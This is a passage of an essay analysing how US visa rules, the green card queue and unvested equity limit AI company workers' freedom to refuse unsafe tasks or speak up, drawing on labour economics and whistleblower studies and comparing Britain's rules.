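To hire a foreigner on an H-1B, an employer usually has to win one of 85,000 new visas in an annual lottery. According to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), the lottery has favoured higher-paid applicants since February 2026. This change helps AI companies. The visa normally lasts three years, and the employer can extend it to six.

Once Ines has her H-1B, another company can take over as sponsor without entering the lottery again. She may be able to start work there as soon as the company files a petition that isn't frivolous, without waiting for a decision, as Shen (2026) explains in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. At this stage she still needs a sponsor, but the visa hardly ties her to any one company.

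Ines becomes more closely tied to her employer when she applies for permanent residence. Her employer normally begins with labour certification, in which it advertises her job and shows the Department of Labor that no qualified American worker is available. This often takes more than a year. The certification covers only that employer and that job, so if Ines leaves, her next employer has to start again.

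The employer then files an immigrant petition, which asks the government to classify her as eligible for a green card. Her place in the queue dates from the day the employer applied for labour certification. Once the government has approved the petition, she normally keeps that date even if she changes jobs, though a new employer has to repeat the certification and the petition. From 180 days after the approval, her old employer also can't stop her from using it to extend her H-1B beyond six years.

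The queue exists because Congress allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and generally lets no more than 7% go to people born in any one country. India's limit is therefore about 9,800, including workers' spouses and children, and far more Indians apply. An Indian engineer in the main skilled categories can wait more than a decade, while a French colleague with the same job and application date may wait a year or two.

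When she nears the front of the queue, she files her last application, for permanent residence from within the country. Once it has been pending for 180 days, it becomes portable, so she can move to a similar job with another employer without a new certification or petition.

| Stage Ines has reached | If she joins a rival that sponsors her | If she leaves with no sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B only | Loses little | Up to 60 days to find one |
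| Labour certification under way | Starts the green card process again | Up to 60 days, and the process lapses |
| Immigrant petition approved | Repeats two steps but keeps her place in the queue | Up to 60 days, but keeps her place |
| Final application pending for 180 days | Loses little if the job is similar | Can usually stay, and work if she has a permit, but still needs a suitable job offer |

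Quitting is riskiest during labour certification, particularly late in the six years. Suppose Ines started on her H-1B in October 2021, so her six years end in September 2027, and her employer applied for certification in January 2026. If she joins a rival in December 2026 and her old employer withdraws its application, the rival has ten months to complete steps that often take longer. She might have to leave the country in 2027 even though her new employer wants to keep her. The move would be much less risky if she waited for an approved petition.

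For someone in this position, "I'll go once the petition is through" may be a sensible plan, but after approval she can no longer use the petition as an excuse to stay. An Indian engineer whose petition the government approved years ago can keep her place in the queue if she moves to a competitor, so she has less reason to stay with a particular company than the length of her wait suggests.

The rules let people of "extraordinary ability", and some professionals whose work is in the national interest, petition for themselves without an employer. A researcher with well-known papers has a good chance of qualifying. An engineer who has spent five years on unpublished infrastructure may be just as valuable to an AI company but have much less evidence to show an immigration officer. Both still have to wait in the queue for their country of birth.

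### Extraordinary ability and student permits

The O-1 visa is for people with a record of extraordinary achievement. It has no lottery, annual limit or six-year maximum, so a rival company can sponsor an O-1 holder at any time of year. But unlike an H-1B holder, she has to wait for approval before she can start the new job. Companies can pay to have the government act on the petition within a few weeks, so the wait matters most to someone who has already lost her job.

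Foreign graduates of American universities often start on a student work permit called optional practical training. It lasts a year, and people with science and engineering degrees can extend it by two more. The permit isn't tied to a sponsor the way an H-1B is, so changing employers is mostly paperwork, although during the two-year extension the employer must meet some extra conditions and agree on a training plan. Graduates can be unemployed for at most 90 days in the first year, and 150 days in total if they get the extension.

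A student permit therefore ties a worker less tightly than an H-1B in the short run. But it expires, and before then the holder needs an employer to enter her in the H-1B lottery. If she resigns in February, she may miss that year's only entry, and she has at most three or four chances in total. Under the new weighting, a smaller salary can also reduce her odds, which makes it riskier to leave an AI company for lower-paid work. Universities and many nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the lottery, so a graduate who objects to the whole industry can still look for work there.

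### Sixty days

When a job ends, H-1B and O-1 holders and their families can stay for up to 60 days or until their authorised stay expires, whichever comes first. According to Fragomen's *DHS Proposes Eliminating Discretionary 60-Day Nonimmigrant Grace Period* (2026), the rule applies whether the worker left voluntarily or not. Ines therefore gets the same grace period whether she resigns in protest or the company fires her.

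If her last day of employment is 1 March, her 60-day grace period runs from 2 March to 30 April. If her authorised stay runs out on 31 March, it ends that day instead. She can't work during the grace period unless a new employer files for her.

The new employer must file its petition by 30 April. Before filing, it needs the Department of Labor to certify a form about her wages, which can take seven working days, so she needs an offer by about the third week of April. Seven weeks is a short time to interview at several companies, particularly if she has to explain why she left the last one.

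An employer can make this easier by delaying the date on which employment ends. When Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, Mark Zuckerberg told staff on visas that they would have a notice period before their employment ended, in addition to any grace period. The same arrangement would help someone who resigns over a safety dispute. If Ines's company kept her on the payroll for two months after she stopped work, she might have until about the end of June, though the law is less clear about people who are paid but no longer working.

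The 60-day grace period is not guaranteed. The government can shorten or refuse it, and Fragomen notes that it rarely did so until recent months. When a job ends, the employer withdraws its H-1B petition, partly to end its duty to pay wages. According to the law firm Fredrikson, immigration lawyers have seen the government respond by sending the worker a notice to appear, the first step towards deportation, in some cases even though a new employer had already filed on time. Immigration judges often dismiss such cases, but a worker deciding whether to argue with her manager can't know that hers would be dismissed.

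### The proposal to abolish the grace period

On 11 September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed to end the 60-day grace period for H-1B, O-1 and several other work visas. It argued that the grace period "disconnects the alien's lawful status from the very basis of eligibility" (IANS, *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace*, 2026). The department also wanted to spare officers from having to establish when each job ended. Before January 2017, the government generally regarded workers as out of status the day after they stopped work, and the rule would restore that position. A worker whose job ended on 1 March would have to leave by 2 March unless she had another right to stay.

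Comments on the proposal closed on 10 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). The department must consider them and issue a final rule before anything changes. Manifest Law (2026) notes that the 2016 rule that created the grace period took about twelve and a half months from proposal to effect. At the same pace, this one would take effect in late September 2027, and somebody would probably sue to stop it. The firm also notes that the proposal does not settle whether people already in their 60 days could finish them, or when employment ends for someone on severance pay or garden leave.

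Abolition would change little for a worker who has arranged her next job, because the rival could file while she was still employed and she could move without a gap. It would affect a worker dismissed without warning far more. According to Shen, her new employer would have to wait for a decision on its petition, and then for her visa, travel and readmission, before she could start. Some people could try to stay by applying to become visitors, but the new employer's petition would then have to wait until the government had approved that application. A company that badly wanted Ines might wait, but she would still have to leave her flat, or at least stop working, for some months.

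The proposal would thus give employers more power over staff who object and stay than over staff who leave for a competitor. That is an odd result if the aim is for employees to raise safety problems inside the company first.

### The fee for new petitions

In September 2025 President Trump proclaimed a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers from abroad. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*), and in July an appeals court declined to suspend that decision (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid…*). The immigration service then agreed to stop collecting the fee but warned that it planned to resume if the court's order was lifted (AILA, 2026, *Federal Court Cases*). In September Trump extended the proclamation to 21 September 2027, and the government's appeal continues.

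Even if the fee were in force, it would not apply to an ordinary transfer. According to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), workers who move to a new H-1B employer or extend their status are exempt. But a worker can lose the exemption if the immigration service decides that they cannot complete the transfer inside the country and must apply for a visa abroad.

If the courts revived the fee and the department abolished the 60-day grace period, a dismissed engineer might have to go abroad before a rival could hire her, and the rival might then owe $100,000 to bring her back. A leading AI company would pay that for a researcher it wanted, given what it already spends on bonuses, but a university or a small safety organisation might not. Today the fee is not in force and the grace period still stands. A worker who stays in her job because she thinks a transfer costs $100,000 is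 mistaken.

The government has also proposed a separate $103,265 fee for petitions that follow the lottery. This would mostly affect graduates on student permits who need their first H-1B, unlike Ines, who already has one.

### The same engineer in London

Britain's Skilled Worker visa is also tied to a named sponsor. If the job ends, the employer reports it to the Home Office, which normally writes to the worker to cut her permission to stay to 60 days, or to the time left on her visa if that is shorter. The 60 days run from the Home Office's decision, so in practice people often have somewhat longer than in the United States. Changing employers is slower than in the United States, though, because the worker needs a new visa decision before she can start the new job.

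The larger difference is the wait for permanent residence. Skilled workers in Britain have long been able to apply after five years, though the government has set out to lengthen the wait for many of them. Britain doesn't limit permanent residence by country of birth, so an Indian engineer at Google DeepMind and a French one with similar records become eligible at the same time. An established researcher may also qualify for a Global Talent visa, which doesn't tie her to an employer. She can resign from DeepMind and spend six months writing about what worried her without breaking the visa's conditions.

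### How many AI researchers does this affect?

MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the strongest of them at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. If first degrees are a rough guide to origin, about 63% came from abroad.

Many of those people have since become permanent residents or citizens, and some with American first degrees are on visas. If half of the 63% had settled permanently, which is a guess, a little under a third of the total would still need a visa. The figures also describe people who write research papers, who are more likely than other staff to qualify for an O-1 or to petition for themselves.

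### Do visa holders change jobs less?

*How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie, 2019) used the National Survey of College Graduates to measure how often visa holders change employers. It found that people on temporary work visas did so voluntarily about as often as similar American-born workers. But job changes jumped when people received permanent residence, from which Hunt and Xie inferred that the application for residence had been reducing mobility by about 20%.

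A reduction of 20% is noticeable but modest. If one in ten comparable workers changes jobs each year, 8% of those in the application would do so. Over five years, the chance of at least one move is

1 − 0.90⁵ ≈ 41% without the reduction, and 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34% with it.

Most of the people who stayed for those five years would have stayed anyway.

Briggs Depew, Peter Norlander and Todd Sørensen (2017) studied Indian employees of six large Indian IT companies operating in the United States, a group that seems especially likely to be stuck with their employer. They used the companies' personnel records, which show both who quit and who went home. The workers moved between firms a good deal, and how much varied with their pay and the state of the economy.

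Abhinav Gupta's study of immigration queues finds a stronger restraint. In 2005, applicants born in India and China suddenly faced long waits for green cards, while similar applicants from most other countries did not. Nobody had chosen an employer with this change in mind, so Gupta could treat it as a natural experiment and compare the two groups. The long waits reduced movement between employers. This comparison is better evidence of cause than one with Americans, who differ from visa holders in many ways that also affect whether they change jobs.

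Kory Kroft and colleagues (2025) used administrative records to follow temporary foreign workers in Canada before and after they gained permanent residence. The share switching jobs rose by about 22 percentage points, and three years later the workers' earnings were about 6% higher.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The Canadian study's rise of 22 percentage points is far larger than Hunt and Xie's fall of 20% from a low starting rate, but many people in the Canadian study had permits that named one employer and didn't let them move as soon as another company filed a form. Hunt and Xie's comparison with Americans averages over every stage, including the early years, when an H-1B holder can transfer easily. Their 20% figure covers only the application for residence, the stage prolonged by the queue Gupta studied. The studies agree that the visa alone restrains people less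 than waiting for a green card does.

Some of the jump in job changes after workers receive a green card also comes from moves they had postponed. A worker who wants to leave in March but waits for her card until September leaves six months late. That delay may matter little for her pay, but it matters a lot if she objects to a release in April, because she will still be working there when it happens.

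AI researchers are probably less restrained than the people in these studies when a rival wants to hire them. The rival has immigration lawyers, can pay for fast decisions and may be able to sponsor an O-1. Depew and colleagues' finding about the economy also suggests this, since the market for AI researchers in 2026 is about as favourable to workers as any market has been. But all four studies count moves to another employer. They don't show how often visa holders decline a task or contradict a manager, which are the acts that fear of sudden dismissal should discourage. They also provide little evidence about people who want to leave the industry, since a competitor's offer doesn't help them.

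### Twitter in November 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and laid off about half its staff on 4 November. Twelve days later he emailed the rest to say they would have to be "extremely hardcore" and work long hours at high intensity. Anyone who wanted to stay had to click a link by 5 p.m. Eastern time the next day. Everyone else would receive three months' severance.

Hundreds of people declined. In press reports that week, current and former staff said that colleagues on work visas did not feel they had the same choice. An American engineer could take the severance Musk offered and rest until the new year, but an H-1B holder who took the same offer had to find a new sponsor within 60 days of her employment ending, when Meta had just cut 11,000 jobs and Amazon was starting its own cuts.

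The episode shows how a visa can tie workers to their employer when several large companies stop hiring at once, but it is weaker evidence of how many people stayed because of their visas. Some visa holders would have stayed for the salary or out of curiosity about what Musk would do, and some of those who left were on visas too. People who stay for several reasons may find it easier to tell a reporter about the visa than about the money. Still, immigration status turns up as a constraint well beyond Twitter, including among the software engineers whom David Widder and colleagues surveyed about their ethical concerns.

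An AI engineer on an H-1B in December 2026 is in a better position than the Twitter staff were, because many companies want to hire her. That could change within a few months if investors lost confidence in AI and the leading companies froze hiring. A visa holder who now has four possible sponsors might then have none, just when companies were under the most pressure to cut corners.

### When the state sets the penalty

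Ines's manager has never mentioned her visa. But Ines knows that he may fire her if she refuses to help with the release, and that the government may then require her to leave the country. Is this duress?

The government certainly uses coercion. It can detain and deport people, and deportation is a clear case of coercion on Anderson's account, which focuses on the power to constrain what others can do. But the government requires only that Ines have any qualified sponsor or leave, whether or not she helps with the release. She is under pressure to obey this manager because he can end her job and the government will remove her if she has none.

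Ines's employer did not make the visa rules, so it resembles the factory owner on Zimmerman's island who had no part in the kidnapping. Zimmerman would say that the employer may exploit her weak position but does not coerce her. This judgement would change if the company had helped make the rules or kept her from something better. An employer that promises every year to start her labour certification and then postpones it is preventing her from reaching a freer position, and may well benefit from the delay.

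Employers benefit from rules that tie workers to them. In 2011 the United Arab Emirates began to let migrant workers change employers when their contracts ended, without the old employer's permission. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang (2016) found that the earnings of migrants already there rose by more than 10%, which suggests that their employers had been paying them less because they could not leave. But American businesses also have an interest in letting visa holders change jobs. The Chamber of Commerce wants the government to keep the grace period because its members hire one another's visa holders.

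A benefit of this kind gives the company some responsibility even if it has threatened nobody. If the company knows that a third of a team can't safely object, it should not treat the team's silence as agreement that the model is safe.

The manager might instead mention the visa. When Ines says she won't sign a report that describes skipped tests as complete, he answers, "You know what happens to your green card if you leave us." He may mean it as a reminder, but she would be right to take it as a threat, because he controls whether she leaves and he said it in reply to her refusal. If he goes further and says he will withdraw her labour certification unless she signs, he is clearly threatening her.

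A company may lawfully stop sponsoring a worker's visa, just as it may dismiss her. An H-1B employer must also tell the government when the job ends, so that notice would not be an act of spite. But, as with threats of dismissal, a manager may not use a lawful power to get something he has no right to demand, such as a false safety report. On Wertheimer's test, threatening to end her sponsorship for this purpose is coercion if she also has no reasonable alternative to complying. That depends on her stage in the immigration process. She has an alternative if she has an approved petition and a rival's offer, but may not if she is in her sixth year on an H-1B with neither.

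The law protects her less than this suggests. The criminal defence of duress requires a threat of unlawful force, whereas deportation involves lawful force, which her manager would not be the one using. If she signed a false report and was charged with fraud, the defence would be very unlikely to succeed. She would have a better chance of challenging a contract, such as a promise of silence, that the company had used the threat to obtain, because a court could find the threat improper and her alternatives inadequate.

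The federal statute on forced labour prohibits obtaining someone's work by abusing the legal process, or threatening to, which can include immigration proceedings. California forbids employers to threaten workers over their immigration status in retaliation for using their rights under its labour laws. Both laws were written with far worse employers in mind, and neither would obviously help an engineer who is asked to do something reckless but legal. Immigration rules also give some protection to H-1B workers who report that an employer has broken its promises about their wages and conditions, but not to those who report a dangerous model.

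### A home or a fortune

Owen would lose $2.5 million in shares if he resigned, while Ines, at worst, would have to leave the city she lives in. It isn't obvious which of them has more to lose, and the answer varies a great deal among visa holders.

Other people can replace the money a worker loses by refusing. A rival can match Owen's grant, a donor can pay a whistleblower's rent, and a court can award lost wages. But nobody can give Ines back the two years in which her daughter would have finished school with her friends. Her refusal also affects people who had no say in it. Her husband's right to stay depends on hers, and if he has a work permit as her spouse, he loses his job too. Spouses are already less secure than they were, because the government no longer extends their work permits automatically while it considers a renewal.

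For some workers, losing immigration status is more serious than losing almost any amount of unvested equity, because it may put their safety at risk. A researcher may face this risk if she has criticised her home country's government, or if that country does not recognise her marriage.

Leaving would be much less of a hardship for other visa holders. A British researcher with no children might go back to London, find a job at another laboratory within a month and see his parents more often. A worker who has to leave the country can also sometimes keep the same job. In April 2025 Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the United States for 12 years, had to leave after the government refused a green card, apparently over a problem with the paperwork. Chen planned to go on working for OpenAI from Vancouver and so would keep a salary, but colleagues still regarded the loss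 of a home as serious. A company would be less likely to make such an arrangement for somebody it had fired for refusing a task.

Probability matters as well as size. Ines might put the chance of dismissal for declining one task at 2%, and the chance of then failing to find a sponsor in 60 days at 10%. Her risk of having to leave is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Many people would accept that risk to keep a false statement out of a safety report. Without the grace period, nearly every dismissal could force her to leave the country, at least for a time, and the risk would be closer to 1 in 50. These numbers are invented, but the tenfold difference comes from the rule, not from her conduct or her employer's. If the department abolishes the 60-day grace period, visa holders who stay silent will have a better excuse.

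The objection that Ines knew the visa was temporary when she accepted it is fair in her first year, but it becomes less convincing the longer she stays. The philosopher Joseph Carens argues in *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013) that people acquire a moral claim to remain in a society simply by living there for a long time. An Indian engineer who has waited eleven years for a green card has formed ties to the country just as her French colleague has, but he received his card in the second year and can now resign without asking anybody's permission to stay.

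A visa holder who begins to have doubts can find out which stage her application has reached, ask an immigration lawyer whether she could petition for herself, and talk to a possible sponsor before she needs one. An hour with the lawyer may show that she is already free to change employers, and if she stays after learning this, she has reasons other than her visa.

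## Do these pressures change what employees do?

People sometimes misjudge their own motives, so Ines could be wrong if she blames her visa for her silence, as could Owen if he blames his unvested shares. Better evidence comes from cases where a rule change made a pressure stronger or weaker for many workers at once. If the pressure matters, those workers should start to behave differently from similar workers the change did not affect.

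These pressures usually change what employees do. Unvested equity delays resignations, and workers complain less when losing their job would hurt them more. But few of the workers studied earned close to what AI researchers earn. An effect on average behaviour also does not show that workers were coerced or should be excused.

### Waiting for shares to vest

In the mid-2000s, a new accounting rule, FAS 123-R, gave many American companies a reason to let stock options vest early that was unrelated to retaining staff. The rule would make them record unvested options as an expense, and they could avoid much of that expense by ending the vesting period before the rule took effect. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied 723 companies that did so. Chief executives at these companies could then keep 33% more of their options if they left, and their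 voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21%.

The date of the change depended on when each company's financial year ended, so it was close to random. Companies are therefore unlikely to have ended vesting because their chief executives were already about to leave. Some of the jump in departures probably came from people who had wanted to leave for years, in which case the rate would later have fallen back. Even so, the effect was large among people who were already rich, which is some evidence that unvested equity still matters once a person has enough to live on.

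Ordinary employees respond too. In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used individual employees' records, from a time when companies gave options to staff broadly and not just to executives, to check whether resignations clustered just after vesting dates. Among people who owned options, quitting rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after vesting. Only voluntary departures rose, as we would expect if people had been waiting for their options to vest. They delayed leaving by three to five months on average, and the effect was stronger for people whose options were worth more.

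Sevinc Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep found in *The Option to Quit* (2018) that after a company made a large grant of options to its workforce, fewer people left for a couple of years. In the third year, departures rose by about as much as they had fallen over those years, so the options seem only to have delayed departures.

These findings apply best to AI workers who are waiting for a particular date, such as a new recruit approaching a vesting cliff. Owen's shares now vest every month, so he has no obvious date to wait for, but leaving is no easier because another $83,000 in shares is always less than a month away. The studies also cover people who left for every kind of reason. Somebody who wants a better job loses little by waiting four months, but somebody who thinks the work is dangerous has a reason to leave now. Coxon, for instance, left Anthropic about two months before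 his first shares would have vested.

### Do options keep staff quiet?

Employees who own options lose money if they expose a fraud that is holding up the share price. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies take advantage of this, using a sample of 663 companies whose shareholders had taken action over false accounts. While the misreporting went on, these companies granted their rank-and-file staff options worth 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. They also granted more than they did in other years.

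In a separate comparison of companies that had misreported, those where no employee blew the whistle had granted options on 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those where one did. Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a reason to keep quiet.

Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found the link between option grants and fewer whistleblowers intriguing, but called the evidence that the grants silence employees "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Companies did not grant the options at random. A fast-growing young company may grant many options because it is short of cash, and may also have loyal staff and few people who check the accounts. It would then have large grants and few whistleblowers even if the grants silenced nobody.

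The sums are puzzling too. Take an invented company worth $2 billion with 5,000 employees. Granting 2.44% instead of 1.37% would give each of them options on about $4,280 more stock. If exposing the fraud cut the share price by a fifth, the extra options would cost each person at most

0.2 × $4,280 = $856.

Many people seem unlikely to hide a fraud for so little. The few employees who knew about it may have held far more options than average, or the options may have kept them quiet by making them feel that the company was theirs. In *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022) studied accounting staff, who are more likely than most to notice a false figure. They found stronger links between these employees' incentives and the quality of the accounts where senior executives' contracts gave the executives more reason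 to misreport. The pay of junior staff may therefore matter most when their superiors also gain from the wrongdoing.

The sample could also miss the strongest cases. If options kept everyone so quiet that shareholders never found out, the company would not be in the data.

The sums are no longer puzzling at an AI company. Anthropic's employees held an average of $43.9 million each at the listing, so a 20% fall in the share price would cost the average holder almost $9 million. But exposing false accounts almost always lowers the share price, because the price depended on the false figures, whereas a warning that a model is dangerous might hardly affect it. The finding therefore applies most directly to an AI worker who knows something that would hurt sales, such as that the company will have to withdraw its best model.

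### The cost of losing a job

Dismissal does less financial harm when unemployment benefits are generous. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in American benefits to test whether the fear of dismissal keeps people from reporting unsafe workplaces. When benefits rose, workers sent the safety regulator more complaints. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not mainly frivolous. The effect was concentrated in companies that seemed more likely to retaliate, such as those with poor employee relations.

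In an earlier abstract, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, they estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This projects well beyond the changes they observed, since higher benefits replace only part of a lost wage. If it is right, the share of potential complaints that the risk of dismissal now suppresses is

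1 − 1/1.369 ≈ 27%.

Silence is difficult to study because people who don't speak up leave no record. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) studied it indirectly, through the quality of the complaints that people did make. If speaking up becomes riskier, people with weak or minor cases should be the first to give up, so a larger share of the remaining complaints should succeed. Their data covered every sexual harassment charge filed with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from 2000 to 2016 and showed which ones ended in a settlement, a payment or a finding for the employee.

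In July 2013, North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. This halved the most that a dismissed worker could receive, from about $14,000 to $7,000. The state made the cuts because its unemployment fund was nearly insolvent, a reason unrelated to harassment. The share of harassment charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points relative to other Southern states, from a starting level of 21%.

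Dahl and Knepper used this to estimate how many charges were missing. After the cut, workers in North Carolina filed 778 charges, and 192 of them, or 24.7%, had merit. Without the cut, the rate would have been 7 points lower, at 17.7%. If all the missing charges would have failed, their number *x* satisfies

192 / (778 + *x*) = 0.177, so *x* ≈ 307.

By this estimate, 28% of the charges people would otherwise have filed never reached the commission. The figure is conservative, because *x* would be larger if some of the missing charges had merit.

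The estimate rests on a debatable interpretation. The total number of charges in North Carolina hardly changed compared with other states, although we might expect it to fall if people were keeping quiet. Dahl and Knepper argue that employers tolerate more harassment when victims are less likely to report it, and that the new cases replaced the missing ones. This is plausible, but the same figures could appear if harassment had worsened for an unrelated reason. Dahl and Knepper published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026.

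### What changes when the worker is rich

An AI engineer would barely notice a cut in unemployment benefits. Dahl and Knepper's model helps to show what she would notice. It gives the value of being out of work as

*V* = *qw* + (1 − *q*)*b*,

where *q* is the chance of finding another job, *w* is what that job pays and *b* is the unemployment benefit. The lower *V* is, the worse the treatment a worker will put up with before she complains. The table uses invented weekly figures.

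| | Shop worker | AI engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another job | 50% | 95% |
| Pay in that job | $600 | $8,000 |
| *V* with a benefit of $350 | $475 | $7,618 |
| *V* with a benefit of $200 | $400 | $7,610 |

Cutting the benefit reduces *V* by 16% for the shop worker and by 0.1% for the engineer. But if AI companies stopped hiring and the engineer's chance of another job fell to 60%, her *V* would fall by 35%, to $4,940. Her chances might also fall if she became known for complaining. So we cannot apply the numbers from North Carolina to her, but the same reasoning holds if we consider the job market instead of the benefit.

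Dahl and Knepper found that a weak job market matters, though less than the benefit cut. Their estimates imply that the rise in American unemployment from 4.5% to 10% in the Great Recession increased the share of charges with merit by about 1.5 percentage points.

The model leaves out savings and immigration status. Ruth could sell all her shares today and live for years without another job. Ines would have to leave the country if she couldn't find one, so *b* could be far below zero for her. Among workers at an AI company, these studies probably apply best to visa holders.

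### Immigration enforcement and secrecy

The mobility studies of visa holders show who changed employer, but not who complained. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) looks at complaints directly, though among workers in a much weaker position than Ines. It opens with an episode from 2005, when immigration agents posing as safety officials called construction workers at a North Carolina air force base to a compulsory safety meeting and arrested the undocumented workers who came. Afterwards, safety complaints dropped in parts of the state's economy with many Hispanic workers and stayed almost flat in the rest.

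Grittner and Johnson tested this more systematically using Secure Communities, a federal programme that counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013. It required local agencies to send immigration authorities the fingerprints of people they arrested, which increased the risk of deportation. Grittner and Johnson compared complaints to the safety regulator across counties, industries and years. Joining reduced complaints by at least 18% and increased injuries by at least 16% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Violations of safety rules also rose. In a later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), they argue that employers spent less on safety once workers were less willing to complain.

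The data did not show who worked at each site, so the estimate relies on the share of Hispanic workers in each industry and county. It also compares two extremes, an entirely Hispanic workforce and one with no Hispanic workers. If the effect is proportional, complaints would fall by about 5% where 30% of the workers were Hispanic.

Many of these workers feared that any contact with the government could lead to their own deportation or a relative's. Ines is in the country legally and can write to a regulator without that fear, but she is afraid that her employer will find out and dismiss her. One result may still apply to her. The programme had no effect on complaints or injuries where a union represented the workers, which Grittner and Johnson attribute to unions' ability to protect workers who complain anonymously. An AI company that wanted to hear from its visa holders could learn from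 this, but a report is only truly anonymous if enough people know about the problem.

There is also some evidence on contracts. Dahl and Knepper describe research by Jason Sockin and colleagues, which found that where the law on nondisclosure agreements became less restrictive, employees gave their companies lower ratings and more of their reviews included words related to bullying or harassment. This seems likely to hold for well-paid workers, since a high salary does not make breaking a contract safer. But reviewing an employer is a much smaller step than exposing a dangerous model.

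### What happens to whistleblowers

Workers' fears of speaking up are easier to judge if we know what happened to people who did. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines people who sued under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Retaliation was common. According to the employees' lawsuits, companies fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16%, threatened them in about 10% and demoted them in about 6%. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation, and companies opened an internal investigation in only 6%. Plaintiffs have an interest in portraying their employers badly, but a dismissal would be hard to invent.

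The long-term damage was smaller than one would expect from these figures. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find a new job. Of these, 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one, 10% took a worse job and 21% became self-employed. The researchers also compared each of up to 1,168 whistleblowers with a colleague of the same sex and similar age in a similar position. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500, and the gap was still there ten years later.

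That figure is rough because Dey and colleagues had no data on what each person earned. They used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived, so someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would show no loss. The sample also includes only people who sued. Those who expected the worst retaliation may have kept quiet, and their losses might have been larger.

In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a summary of the same research, Dey and colleagues report that rank-and-file employees bore most of the costs, while managers did not seem to lose much. This is encouraging for senior AI researchers, who may also have savings, a reputation and friends at other companies. But data on a neighbourhood's median income does not capture forfeited shares. An engineer who lost $2.5 million in unvested equity and found another job at the same salary could appear in such data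 to have lost nothing.

Whistleblowers under this law could also expect an average reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years, though people whose cases fail get nothing. Someone who warns the public about a lawful but dangerous model would get no such reward, so the finding that whistleblowers roughly break even does not apply to most warnings about AI safety.

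### What software engineers report

None of the studies discussed so far asked people why they acted as they did. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about them. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

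Many participants said money had limited what they could do. When asked what had made it harder to act, one wrote "Reliance on the job to survive" and another wrote "Money". Others explained why it had been easier for them. One was single and had little debt, one had savings, and one had received life insurance money after his father died and no longer needed the pay cheque. An interviewee said Indians on H-1B visas often have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available.

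One consultant faced several pressures at once. A client wanted software that rounded off the coordinates of houses, which would have led an insurer to wrongly deny some people flood insurance. The consultant proposed having the software flag doubtful cases for a further check. The client refused, and the consultant's manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. He resigned. His parents had said they would keep him from ending up on the street, and he thought programmers could always find work, even in the 2008 crisis. But he worried about bad references, and the conflict left him anxious and depressed.

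Other obstacles had little to do with money, visas or contracts. Some people found it hard to object because their boss was friendly. An interviewee at a payday lender thought complaining was pointless because he objected to the whole business. An AI engineer who thinks nobody should be building more powerful models is in much the same position. Even if he faced no financial pressure, his manager couldn't act on his complaint.

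We cannot tell from the study how common any of this is, because participants chose to take part. Suppose that 10,000 engineers have had an ethical concern, and that money kept 2,000 of them (20%) from acting on it. If 3% of those 2,000 answer a survey but only 1% of the other 8,000 do, 60 of the 140 respondents, or 43%, will be people whom money held back. If the response rates are reversed, the figure will be 20 of 260, or 8%. Widder and colleagues say that their results do not support general claims about prevalence, and that people may remember their own conduct more favorably than it deserves.

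The interviews still help explain how the pressures work. One participant said that when you have dependants or medical conditions, you give ethics less weight, until you "talk yourself into" thinking there is no real choice. If he is right, some workers who sincerely say they had no choice did have one.

### From an effect to an excuse

Rewards change behaviour too. Between 1994 and 2012, three appeals court decisions made it more profitable to sue under the False Claims Act, and Dey and colleagues found that the affected courts then received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The decisions encouraged people to sue without coercing them. Because an inducement can have a larger effect than a threat, the size of an effect does not show which one caused it.

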